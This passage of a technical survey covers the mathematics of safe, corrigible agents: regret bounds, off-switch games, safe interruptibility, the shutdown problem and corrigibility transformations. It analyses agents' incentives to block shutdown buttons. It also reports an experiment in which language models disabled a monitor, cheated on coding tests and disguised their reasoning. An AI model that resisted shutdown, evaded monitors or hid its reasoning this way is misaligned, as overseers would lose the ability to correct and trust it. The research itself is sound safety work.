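Appel and Kosoy control both kinds of error by generating the forecasts with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the forecasts differ from it. A pessimistic bettor profits whenever the forecasts overstate the reward. Because the market sets its odds to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, no bettor can keep winning, and both errors stay small. With 1,000 hypotheses, a million steps and a 0.1 percent chance of failure, the total overstatement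 is at most about 5,400.

The regret depends on how fast the coefficient shrinks with ε. The table gives the regret's order of growth, with values for a million steps in brackets, leaving out constants, logarithms and the regret added by estimation.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) (1,000) | none from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) (31,600) | T^(1/2) (1,000) |
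| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) (100,000) | T^(3/4) (31,600) |

The bounds don't match, but both depend on how fast the coefficient shrinks with ε. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve regret of order T^q for any q below 1. If it shrinks like some power of ε and good forecasts are available, the algorithm achieves regret of order T^q for some q below 1.

For linear problems with finitely many outcomes, this approach reduces the factor d² in Kosoy's bound to d, which shows that the square was unnecessary. It also improves the rate for learning a robust decision process online from T^(2/3) to √T over T episodes. For the parcel robot's eight states and four actions, though, the new bound drops below the old one only after about eight million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

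### Infra-Bayesian agents in practice

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds a small infra-Bayesian agent and compares it with Bayesian ones. With a single ordinary prior and no unresolved sets, the infra-Bayesian agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one.

In their next test, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism resets both probabilities at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent that is wrongly certain the probabilities are 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2 takes arm 1, and may average only 0.3. Its regret can reach 0.5 per step, compared with 0.3 for the infra-Bayesian agent. But as Aryal and colleagues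 acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also take arm 2.

They defend the agent's refusal to switch even if arm 1 keeps giving higher rewards, since an opponent might be luring it there. That refusal can lose 300,000 in reward over a million steps, and the uncertainty doesn't make it necessary. However the mechanism sets the probabilities, Exp3 would fall at most about 3,100 short of the better arm's total, and so at most about 3,100 short of the guaranteed 0.4 per step.

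Another test uses Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box containing $1. The infra-Bayesian agent correctly takes only the closed box when the predictor's accuracy is above 55 percent. It knows all the rules in advance, so this tests its decision rule and not its learning.

In the last experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm is also a trap, with a small chance of giving −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent leaves open whether the world is safe or risky, while each Bayesian agent gives the risky world a prior probability. The table shows the results for Bayesian agents that always take the arm with the highest expected reward.

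| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's.

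### When nature is not hostile

The figures for the trap experiment are consistent with runs of 100 steps and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull. In a safe world, taking the worse arm loses 0.4 per step, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent took it on 99 of the 100 steps. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly.

An agent can have zero regret by Kosoy's definition and still give up reward in a friendly world. The dial setting at right angles to the best guaranteed setting guarantees nothing, but it allows nature to deliver every parcel in perfect condition. If nature always did so, a robot that used that setting for a million steps would earn a million, while one that stayed at the best guaranteed setting would earn 333,000.

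The loss can be smaller if the hypothesis class also contains more precise hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy point out that several hypotheses can be true of the same environment. By their account, an agent with low regret for every hypothesis earns at least about the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees. If "this setting always delivers parcels in perfect condition" is among the hypotheses and is true, the robot has to find that setting to keep its regret low.

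In the trap experiment, a robot that treated "safe" and "risky" as separate hypotheses could take the arm with the higher reward until the first catastrophe. In a risky world, the first catastrophe comes after 100 pulls on average, and the expected regret is about 960 however long the run lasts. Avoiding the arm forever loses 0.4 per step in a safe world, which adds up to 40 over 100 steps and 400,000 over a million. Testing the arm therefore has the lower worst-case regret beyond about 2,400 steps, but only because the run continues after a catastrophe. If a catastrophe ended the run, testing the arm in a risky world would put all later reward at risk, as with the two doors.

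## Does accepting correction or shutdown reduce performance?

In the trap experiment, a person who knew which arm was dangerous could have stopped the agent before it pulled that arm. But in the methods described so far, the agent's own rules determine when it gives up control. The Golden Handcuffs agent, for example, hands over control when its best plan looks bad. A designer may also want a robot to give way whenever a person decides to correct it or switch it off. Giving way loses reward if the person is wrong, and the robot may have an incentive to prevent the person from intervening.

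### One decision with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a single decision. A robot that tries to maximise a person's utility is considering one action, but only the person knows what the action is worth. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

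Suppose the parcel robot is about to clear a stack of boxes that may hold someone's unfinished work. It believes clearing them is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot waits, an informed person allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

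Waiting for a rational, informed person to decide never lowers expected value. Let U be the unknown value of the action, and let switching off have value 0. The person always picks the larger of U and 0, so the expected value of waiting is at least that of acting or switching off. Waiting is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

The proof depends on the link between the person's choice and U. If the person switched the agent off at random, regardless of U, waiting would be worth an average of acting and switching off, which is never more than the better of the two.

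### What a mistaken person costs

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, regardless of the stakes. Waiting is then worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e, which reaches 0 at e = 3/7, or about 0.43. Above that error rate, the robot does better by switching itself off.

The more confident a robot is that its action is good, the more reliable the person must be for waiting to be the better choice. If the action is good with probability 0.9 and the person errs with probability e, acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.18. If the action is good with probability 0.99, e must be below 0.02. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for a robot that is certain of the action's utility U, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

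The table separates the cost of waiting from the cost of the person's mistakes.

| | Action good with probability 0.6 | Action good with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice without asking | 0 | 9.7 |
| Waiting for a person who is always right | 6 | 9.9 |
| Waiting for a person who is wrong 10% of the time | 4.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, if the person's time costs 1 | 3.6 | 7.9 |

In the second column, a robot that must always wait does about 1.8 worse than one that acts. It gains 0.2 from the person's knowledge, but loses 1 for taking the person's time and about 1 from the person's mistakes.

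Making a robot less certain than the evidence warrants can encourage it to wait, but it can also reduce performance. Suppose the action is good with probability 0.99 and the person errs 5 percent of the time. A robot that estimates the probability at 0.9 will wait, and its average reward will be 9.4 instead of the 9.7 it would get by acting. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced value more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from.

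### Orders from an imperfect person

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive an order from a person at every step. One carries out every order. The other treats all the orders so far as evidence about what the person wants, then takes the action with the highest expected value. The paper proves that if the second robot has a correct model of the person, it never does worse on average than the first. Blind obedience is optimal if and only if the person always gives the best order.

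Suppose the ramp is always better than the lift by 1, but the person orders the lift by mistake 20 percent of the time. A robot that always obeys loses 200,000 on average over a million steps. A robot that follows the majority of all orders so far, including the latest, makes fewer than one mistake on average, however long it runs.

This advantage depends on the robot's model. Suppose the ramp breaks after 10,000 steps, and the model does not represent the ramp's condition. The record contains about 6,000 more orders for the ramp than for the lift, so the robot takes about 10,000 more steps to switch to the lift. It loses about 10,000 in that time, while an obedient robot would lose 2,000.

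Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omits features the person cares about obeys too little, while irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. They therefore recommend erring toward a model with more features. They also note that a robot that estimates the person's preferences by maximum likelihood (choosing the preferences that make the orders most probable) should nearly always obey the first order. If it often doesn't, its model probably lacks something, and it should go back to obeying.

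### When the robot knows something the person doesn't

Even a perfectly rational person can make a bad decision without the right information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these values:

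| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person must decide based only on the version. Running unknown code is worth −1 on average under version 1.0 and +2 under version 2.0, so the person allows it only under version 2.0, and the pair earns 1 on average. In the best joint plan, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, which earns 1.75 on average. This plan bypasses the off switch for legacy code, so a rule against bypassing it loses 43 percent of the value.

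The loss disappears if the assistant can tell the person which code it has. The person then allows only matching code, and the pair earns 2 when the assistant always waits. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the person knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, always waiting is optimal. If the assistant knows everything relevant that the person knows, it never needs to wait.

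Between these extremes, more information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but telling the person more, or the assistant less, can unexpectedly make it optimal for the assistant to wait less often. A communication channel too narrow to carry everything can have the same effect.

### Learning while people interrupt

A robot that is still learning may learn the wrong behavior from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, someone shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designer wanted it to carry in boxes.

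In the formal example, the discount factor is 0.5. Staying in one place earns 0.9 per step, for a total value of 1.8. Moving back and forth earns 1 per step, for a total value of 2, but takes the robot to a place where a person can force it into an action worth 0. If the person does so at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. A robot that counts interruptions as part of the task therefore stays in one place.

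Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if its own policy converges to the best policy for a world without interruptions, even while people keep interrupting it. Whether a learner qualifies can depend on one detail of its update rule:

- Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, even if a person then forces a different one. It is safely interruptible.
- Sarsa, another standard method, uses the action that actually follows. Forced actions lower its estimates, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.
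- Safe-Sarsa uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one. This small change makes it safely interruptible.

The bias therefore comes from the learning rule, though the interruptions themselves still reduce reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) adds that policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, have the same problem as Sarsa. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows that whether a learner adapts to interruptions cannot be predicted from whether it is "off-policy", meaning able to learn about one policy while following another. Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is not, which was the usual explanation for their difference, but one on-policy generalisation of Sarsa ends up matching Q-learning.

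The guarantee also requires the button to fail sometimes. If every press worked, the robot might never find out what its actions lead to in the states where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the robot ignore a press with a probability that falls slowly to zero. In one of their schedules, on the nth visit to a state, the robot ignores a press and explores, each with probability 1/√n. If someone presses the button on each of a million visits, the robot ignores about 2,000 presses but explores on only about 14 of those 2,000 visits. A second schedule uses probabilities of 1/log t at step t, so the robot ignores about 79,000 presses if someone presses the button at each of a million steps.

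Orseau and Armstrong ask whether the button could become reliable faster. Under the first schedule, it apparently could, because the proof requires only that the probability of exploring times the probability of ignoring a press shrink no faster than 1/n. If the robot explores with probability 1/ln n and ignores presses with probability (ln n)/n, the proof still works, and the button fails only about 95 times in a million presses. The number of failures must keep growing, though, because the robot has to try every action infinitely often.

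These results assume a finite MDP in which the robot can get from any state to any other, so they do not cover a button meant to stop the robot from falling down the stairs, where ignoring a single press could be fatal. Orseau and Armstrong extend weak asymptotic optimality under interruption to all deterministic computable environments, but their agent explores persistently, which exposes it to the risk of destruction that Cohen, Catt and Hutter identified.

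### What a planner will pay to keep the button unpressed

Q-learning ignores interruptions, but a robot that plans ahead may take them into account. Suppose it expects a reward of 1 per step while it is on and nothing once it is off. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, staying on is worth 100. If someone has a 10 percent chance of pressing the off button now, and blocking the button would reduce that chance to 1 percent, blocking is worth up to 9. With γ = 0.999, blocking is worth up to 90.

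Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about such agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out the six assumptions behind the first:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference to it.
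- It plans by predicting its own later choices.
- It cares about what results from tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

Such an agent reliably acts to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and tries to cause a press if it prefers what it expects afterward. In an earlier version of *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley adds that patience trades off against shutdownability, because a more patient agent will give up more to manipulate the button. These theorems describe incentives and give no lower bound on the reward that every shutdownable agent must lose.

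The sixth assumption is open to challenge. Thorstad compares an obedient agent to a dog that would rather eat something it has found but drops it when its owner asks, so the dog's preference depends on the request. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) similarly concludes that a robot with a single additive utility can be both useful and shutdownable only if its preference about shutdown depends on the instruction.

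Thornley (2025) proposes instead that agents have preferences only between histories of the same length, so that they will not give up reward to make their own history longer. This can reduce performance. If a breakdown shortens a history in the same way as a shutdown, a robot with 100 steps of reward ahead will not spend one step to avoid a 10 percent chance of breaking down. Skipping that step saves one step of reward but loses 10 on average. Thorstad argues that alignment methods developed for the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. Thorstad leaves open whether the tax is worthwhile, but expects a clearer picture of why and how much agents resist shutdown to help settle the question.

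### A goal that accepts updates at no cost

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proves that almost any goal has a corrigible version (one that gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates sent through designated channels) with no loss of performance before the first update request. Shutdown counts as an update. The construction works as follows:

1. Give the agent the ability to refuse any update at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on blocking requests.
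2. Calculate what each action would be worth under the original goal if the agent refused all updates during that action.
3. Reward the agent immediately with that value, plus a small bonus if it chose to accept updates. The agent maximises only this immediate reward.

Suppose the parcel robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching an office. The direct route has a 50 percent chance of triggering a shutdown request, and a detour that reduces the reward by 1 lets the robot disable the signal first. The table shows the values with a bonus of 0.1.

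| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the signal first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the signal first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot now takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. It actually earns only 5 on average under the original goal, but the whole loss comes after a shutdown request, and the theorem excludes losses after a request. Stopping was the right outcome if the request was justified. If the request was a mistake, the overseer's error caused the loss of 5.

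The theorem requires that the original goal place no value on which goal the agent has. It also assumes, roughly, that an action has the same consequences whatever goal motivates it. If people treated corrigible robots differently, those robots could perform better or worse than others, though Hudson expects people to cooperate with them more. Every way of blocking requests must also have some downside for the agent, because the construction does not discourage blocking that has none.

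This does not contradict Thornley's first theorem, because the transformed goal violates the sixth assumption by rewarding the agent for choosing to accept rather than for what follows. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standard when updates have no effect. The remaining difficulty is in training, because the agent has to learn what would happen if it refused. Hudson suggests letting some "accepting" actions ignore updates during training, much as Orseau and Armstrong's robot sometimes ignores the button.

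Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, models with the ordinary goal did so 73 percent of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1 percent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 percent to 0.1 percent. Accepting shutdown did not stop the models from trying to cheat, which they still did 92 percent of the time, but the monitor caught nearly all of these attempts.

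### Safety rewards that outweigh the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate rewards, from most to least weight: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights differ enough that no gain on the task can make up for violating the safety rules.

For a single decision, Nayebi bounds the probability that an imperfectly trained agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. This probability is at most Cε, where ε is the planning error plus four times the error in the learned rewards, and C depends on the gaps. With task rewards between −1 and 1, the weights 10, 6, 5, 4 and 1 can give C = 1. If both errors are 0.002, the probability is then at most 1 percent.

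This agent always waits, which would earn only 1 in the file-deletion game if it couldn't send messages. But Nayebi's version lets the assistant send them, so it could truthfully report the type of code and the pair would earn 2. Nayebi also proves that the person does at least as well on average as with immediate shutdown, provided the person stops the agent whenever the task looks harmful and shutdown itself does no harm. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses the same standard. This standard is modest because an agent that earns 0.01 when 10 is available meets it.

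The guarantee for several steps is much weaker. It requires each safety gap to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible reward. The inequalities imply that no choice of weights can satisfy this unless γ is below 1/11, so a reward one step away must count for less than an eleventh of a reward now. A patient agent with a weighted sum of rewards might commit one violation now to prevent several later ones, and the condition is meant to exclude such trades.

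The bound on failures also grows like γ^(−T) over T steps. With γ = 0.05 and ten steps, this factor multiplies the error by about 5 × 10^11. Late violations barely affect a heavily discounted total, so a planner whose total is nearly optimal could still commit them. The factor comes from measuring the planning error only from the start. If the planner were also nearly optimal from every later step, the failure probabilities could be added up.

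Nayebi's bound on the benefit to the person over several steps is non-negative only if the agent always earns the maximum possible task reward and makes no errors.

### Learning to help

An assistant may also lose reward because it does not yet understand what a person's actions mean. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who receive the same reward at each of T steps. At each step, the person has a preference that the assistant can't see, such as which parcel is urgent. The person acts first, and the assistant sees that action and responds. The person's actions therefore contribute to the task and also signal the preference to the assistant.

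Assistance regret compares the total reward earned by the person and the assistant with that of the best fixed pair of policies, one for each of them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose regret over T steps is of order T^(3/4), or √T if the person and the assistant agree in advance on how sequences of the person's actions correspond to policies for the assistant. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is about 31,600 without such an agreement and 1,000 with one.

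These figures compare the pair with only 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best total. If the best pair of policies would earn 900,000, the standard is about 569,000. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can achieve sublinear regret against a higher fraction unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. With four actions on each side, both bounds exceed a million once the stated factors for the number of actions and the logarithms are included, so they don't yet guarantee anything at a million steps.

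No algorithm can improve on the order √T, but deference does not cause that limit. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues derive it from the standard lower bound for online learning, which applies equally to a learner with no off switch or overseer. The limit also doesn't include losses from an overseer's mistakes, because the person in the model knows the true preference at every step.

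## How much computation does caution require?

The 63 percent limit in assistance games applies only to efficient algorithms. Computing time can also limit other cautious agents. As with regret, the computation needed may be inherent in the problem or specific to the proposed algorithm.

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. To prove a problem hard, they often show that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for a puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle is to decide whether some setting of yes-or-no variables makes every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Checking one setting is easy, but 30 variables have about a billion settings, and nobody knows a method that is fast in the worst case. Problems at least as hard as 3SAT are called NP-hard. If 3SAT has no fast method,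 as is widely assumed, then no NP-hard problem has one either.

### Finding the way home

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) study a robot that explores a building without a mentor and must be able to get home. The robot assigns a probability to each possible layout of the building. Its exploration is δ-safe if, when someone recalls it at a random moment, some return policy brings it home with probability at least δ. They prove that imposing this condition is NP-hard.

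The proof represents a 3SAT puzzle as a building. On its way home from the far end, the robot must pass through one of three rooms for each clause. Each room corresponds to one condition in the clause, and its exit opens only if that condition is true. The robot considers all settings of the variables equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

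The problem is hard because a single variable can control doors in many rooms. If each door opened independently of the others, the robot could pick the door most likely to open at each stage.

Moldovan and Abbeel's theorem is about whether any safe policy exists, but their proof shows only that it is hard to tell whether one particular trip is safe. A robot that may stay at home always has a safe policy, whether or not that trip is safe. With 30 variables, the chance of return in a solvable case can be as low as one in a billion, so the proof doesn't rule out a fast method that estimates that chance to within 1 percent.

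Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the hard problem by using a stricter test. They replace all the possible layouts with a single average one and subtract an allowance for uncertainty at each step, so the test never overstates the chance of return. The robot then solves two ordinary planning problems, one for the way home and one for exploration within the safety limit. The test can be too cautious. In one of their grid worlds, a move has a 20 percent chance of cutting off the return, but the test counts it as 40 percent. A robot required to keep at least a 70 percent chance of return would refuse this move, although the actual chance is 80 percent.

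Moldovan and Abbeel also simulated a rover on a map of Mars with 5,000 squares. Planning took 1.6 seconds per step without a safety limit and between 4.6 and 10.9 seconds with one. Over 15,000 steps, that is about 7 hours for the unsafe explorer and 24 hours for one that had to stay 98 percent safe. The unsafe explorer soon got stuck in a crater, and the safe one learned more than twice as much about the terrain. They add that existing exploration methods approximate NP-hard problems, so unsafe explorers weren't optimal either.

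### When one fact affects many doors

Robust planning is a clearer case of caution making a problem harder. A linear program solves an ordinary MDP in polynomial time, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* notes. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) use past observations to build a region that contains the true transition probabilities with a chosen confidence, then look for the policy with the best worst case in that region. This problem is NP-hard for general regions, even convex ones, according to *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that even approximating the worst case of a single policy is NP-hard.

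A variation on the 3SAT building shows why. Suppose someone sends the robot on one of 100 errands at random, and each errand passes three checkpoints. Thirty unknown facts about the building, such as whether a certain fuse has blown, determine which checkpoints are closed. The same fact can close one checkpoint when it is true and another when it is false. To ruin every errand, an opponent must set the 30 facts so that each errand meets at least one closed checkpoint, which is a 3SAT puzzle with 100 clauses. The robot has no decisions to make here, so even calculating how badly a fixed policy could do is hard.

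The problem becomes easy if the opponent can choose each state's probabilities independently, an assumption called rectangularity. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that a single choice by the opponent is then the worst for every state at once. A planner can find the worst case one state at a time and repeat the calculation until the values settle. Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), treat the opponent's task as an MDP in which the opponent minimises the reward.

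For the parcel robot with eight states, four actions and γ = 0.99, each round takes 32 small worst-case calculations and reduces the error by 1 percent. Reducing an error of 100 to 0.01 takes about 920 rounds, or 29,000 calculations. An ordinary planner computes about 29,000 averages instead. If the designer measures distance by total variation, each worst-case calculation takes little more work than computing an average and sorting eight numbers.

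The independence assumption can reduce reward, however. Suppose a cleaner always blocks exactly one of two corridors. A robot that tries one and then the other always gets through. If the designer treats the corridors as independent, the opponent can block both, so the robot plans as if it could never get through.

In one compromise between the two extremes, a few shared factors determine all the transition probabilities, and the opponent chooses each factor independently. Planning still takes polynomial time. But *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that any set with dependencies that remains compatible with dynamic programming (this state-by-state method) has an equivalent rectangular set. Without such structure, the best policy may depend on the whole history, and after ten steps the parcel robot could have any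 of about 9 × 10^15 histories.

### Five years of listing policies

Kosoy's delegating agent goes through all N of its hypotheses several times at every step. With 100 hypotheses and four actions, that takes on the order of 1,000 operations per step. Ordinary posterior sampling also has to update all N probabilities, so the safety checks multiply the work by only a small factor. Both methods would be slow with 2^30 hypotheses, one for each combination of 30 yes-or-no facts. But the horizon that the regret guarantee requires grows so fast with N that the guarantee stops being useful long before the computation becomes impractical.

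The list in the 2024 algorithm by Plaut and colleagues can have up to (41/ε)^d policies, where d is the VC dimension. For one-dimensional states and a million steps, the recommended ε is 0.0001, so the list can have up to 410,000^d policies. The running time in the table is this number multiplied by the number of steps.

| VC dimension d | Policies on the list | Operations | Time at a billion operations per second |
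|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410,000 | 4.1 × 10^11 | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 1.7 × 10^11 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 5 years |
| 3 | 6.9 × 10^16 | 6.9 × 10^22 | 2 million years |

A small change would cut these times by a factor of about ten. The weights change only on the 100,000 steps with spot checks, so the robot can store running totals and reuse them on the other steps. For d = 2, it would then need about half a year of computing and 1.3 terabytes for the weights.

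Almost none of this work comes from caution. The list is part of Hedge, the ordinary learner that proposes actions. The cautious part compares each new load with the about 10,000 earlier loads in the notes. Over a million steps, that is 10^10 comparisons, which take ten seconds at a billion comparisons per second.

The list is also unnecessary when a faster learner exists. The method in the 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues works with any learner that makes few mistakes. Suppose the mentor uses the lift only for weights in some interval, and the weights are uniformly random. A learner can remember the lightest and heaviest loads it has seen the mentor move by lift, and propose the lift only for weights between them. This takes two comparisons per step. If the learner sees every answer, it makes fewer than 30 mistakes on average in a million steps. Replacing the list with this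 learner cuts the running time for this class from five years to seconds.

For other classes, even finding one rule that fits the mentor's past answers is NP-hard. The cautious algorithm is slow for these classes because ordinary learning is already slow.

### Planning across whole worlds

Agents that consider every computable world can't run at all without restrictions, and Cohen and Hutter say they give up tractability to get their safety guarantee. Even with limits on each world-model's time and memory, such an agent is slow if it has to run every program. There are about a billion 30-bit programs. If each takes 1,000 operations, a computer doing a billion operations per second would take 17 minutes to make a single prediction. With 100-bit programs, it would take 4 × 10^16 years. An ordinary Bayesian agent with the same prior has to run the same programs.

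Planning adds a further difficulty. Suppose the robot sets 30 switches one after another and sees the result only at the end. Each of 100 possible worlds corresponds to one clause of a 3SAT puzzle, and the robot earns 1 in that world if its settings satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. A plan with a worst-case value of 1 satisfies every clause, so a pessimistic robot that finds one has solved the puzzle.

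But a Bayes-optimal robot that considers the worlds equally likely faces the same puzzle, because only a solution earns 1 on average. Pessimism therefore doesn't increase the worst-case difficulty in this example. A robot that uses posterior sampling has an easier task, because it draws one world and satisfies one clause, but it may earn less.

### How many bits does agreement take?

People also have to tell a machine what they want. In the model of Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, N agents, some human and some artificial, start with different beliefs. They exchange messages about M objectives until, with high probability, any two agents' estimates of each objective differ by at most ε. Even if all the agents are rational and have unlimited computing power, some cases require on the order of

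MN² log(1/ε)

bits under any protocol. For one person, one machine, 100 objectives and ε = 0.01, that is about 2,700 bits if we ignore constants, or a few sentences of text. The bound becomes a serious obstacle only when there are vast numbers of objectives, such as a separate one for every state of the world.

A second bound covers protocols in which each bit changes beliefs only gradually and the agents first construct a shared prior in a particular way. It is of order

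MN²(Dν + log(1/ε))

where D is the number of possible states and ν is the distance between the agents' initial beliefs. With ν = 0.1 and 30 yes-or-no facts describing each state, the same 100 objectives take about 4 × 10^10 bits, or 5 gigabytes. With 100 such facts, they take 5 × 10^31 bits.

A reckless machine that pursued the same objectives would also need this information, so the need for these bits does not come from caution. Nayebi concludes that designers should choose a small set of objectives, which motivates the agent with five separate rewards. With M = 5, the first bound falls to about 130 bits.

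The bound applies whether a learning agent acquires these bits in pretraining or later. A language model may already have acquired them in pretraining, when it learns from a large body of text. Thirty trillion tokens (word fragments) hold about 10^15 bits, more than the network can store. People might then only have to give the model a short pointer to values it has already learned about. Such a pointer is a compressed index into a large space of hypotheses, and it works only if training has already resolved the same ambiguities.

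Both points seem right. Bits from pretraining take none of an overseer's time, because the text already exists. But 10^15 bits would be enough for the example with 30 facts and far too few for the one with 100.

Nayebi's figures are much larger when computing power is limited. For two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances, the number of basic operations given by the formula has about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one protocol, so it doesn't show that agreement takes that long.

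Nayebi proves a lower bound for protocols that learn about beliefs by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ only about an event with a probability of one in a billion, they need on the order of a billion samples. Any learner that relies on random samples has trouble with events this rare. But someone who already knew which of 2^30 (about a billion) states mattered could name it in 30 bits.

### Checking that an agent stays corrigible

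In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi shows that no program can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever resist correction. For any program P, one can build an agent that runs P, disables its off switch if P halts, and does nothing else. A program that could determine whether this agent ever disables its off switch could also determine whether P halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that for every P.

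The same argument shows that no program can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever deliver a parcel, so this limit is not specific to safety. Some agents are still easy to check. For a parcel robot with eight states and a fixed policy, a checker only has to list the states the robot can reach.

Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to use only the kinds of agent that can be checked, and proposes checking a limited number of steps instead. Nayebi states that a randomised checker can then decide in polynomial time whether the probability of misbehaviour is zero.

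That seems too strong for agents that act at random. An agent could toss a coin for each variable in a 3SAT puzzle and disable its off switch only if the results solve the puzzle. To decide whether the probability of misbehaviour is exactly zero, the checker would have to determine whether the puzzle has a solution. Test runs can only put an upper limit on the probability. After 3,000 runs without misbehaviour, a designer can be 95 percent confident that the probability is below about 0.1 percent per run. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take about three billion such runs.
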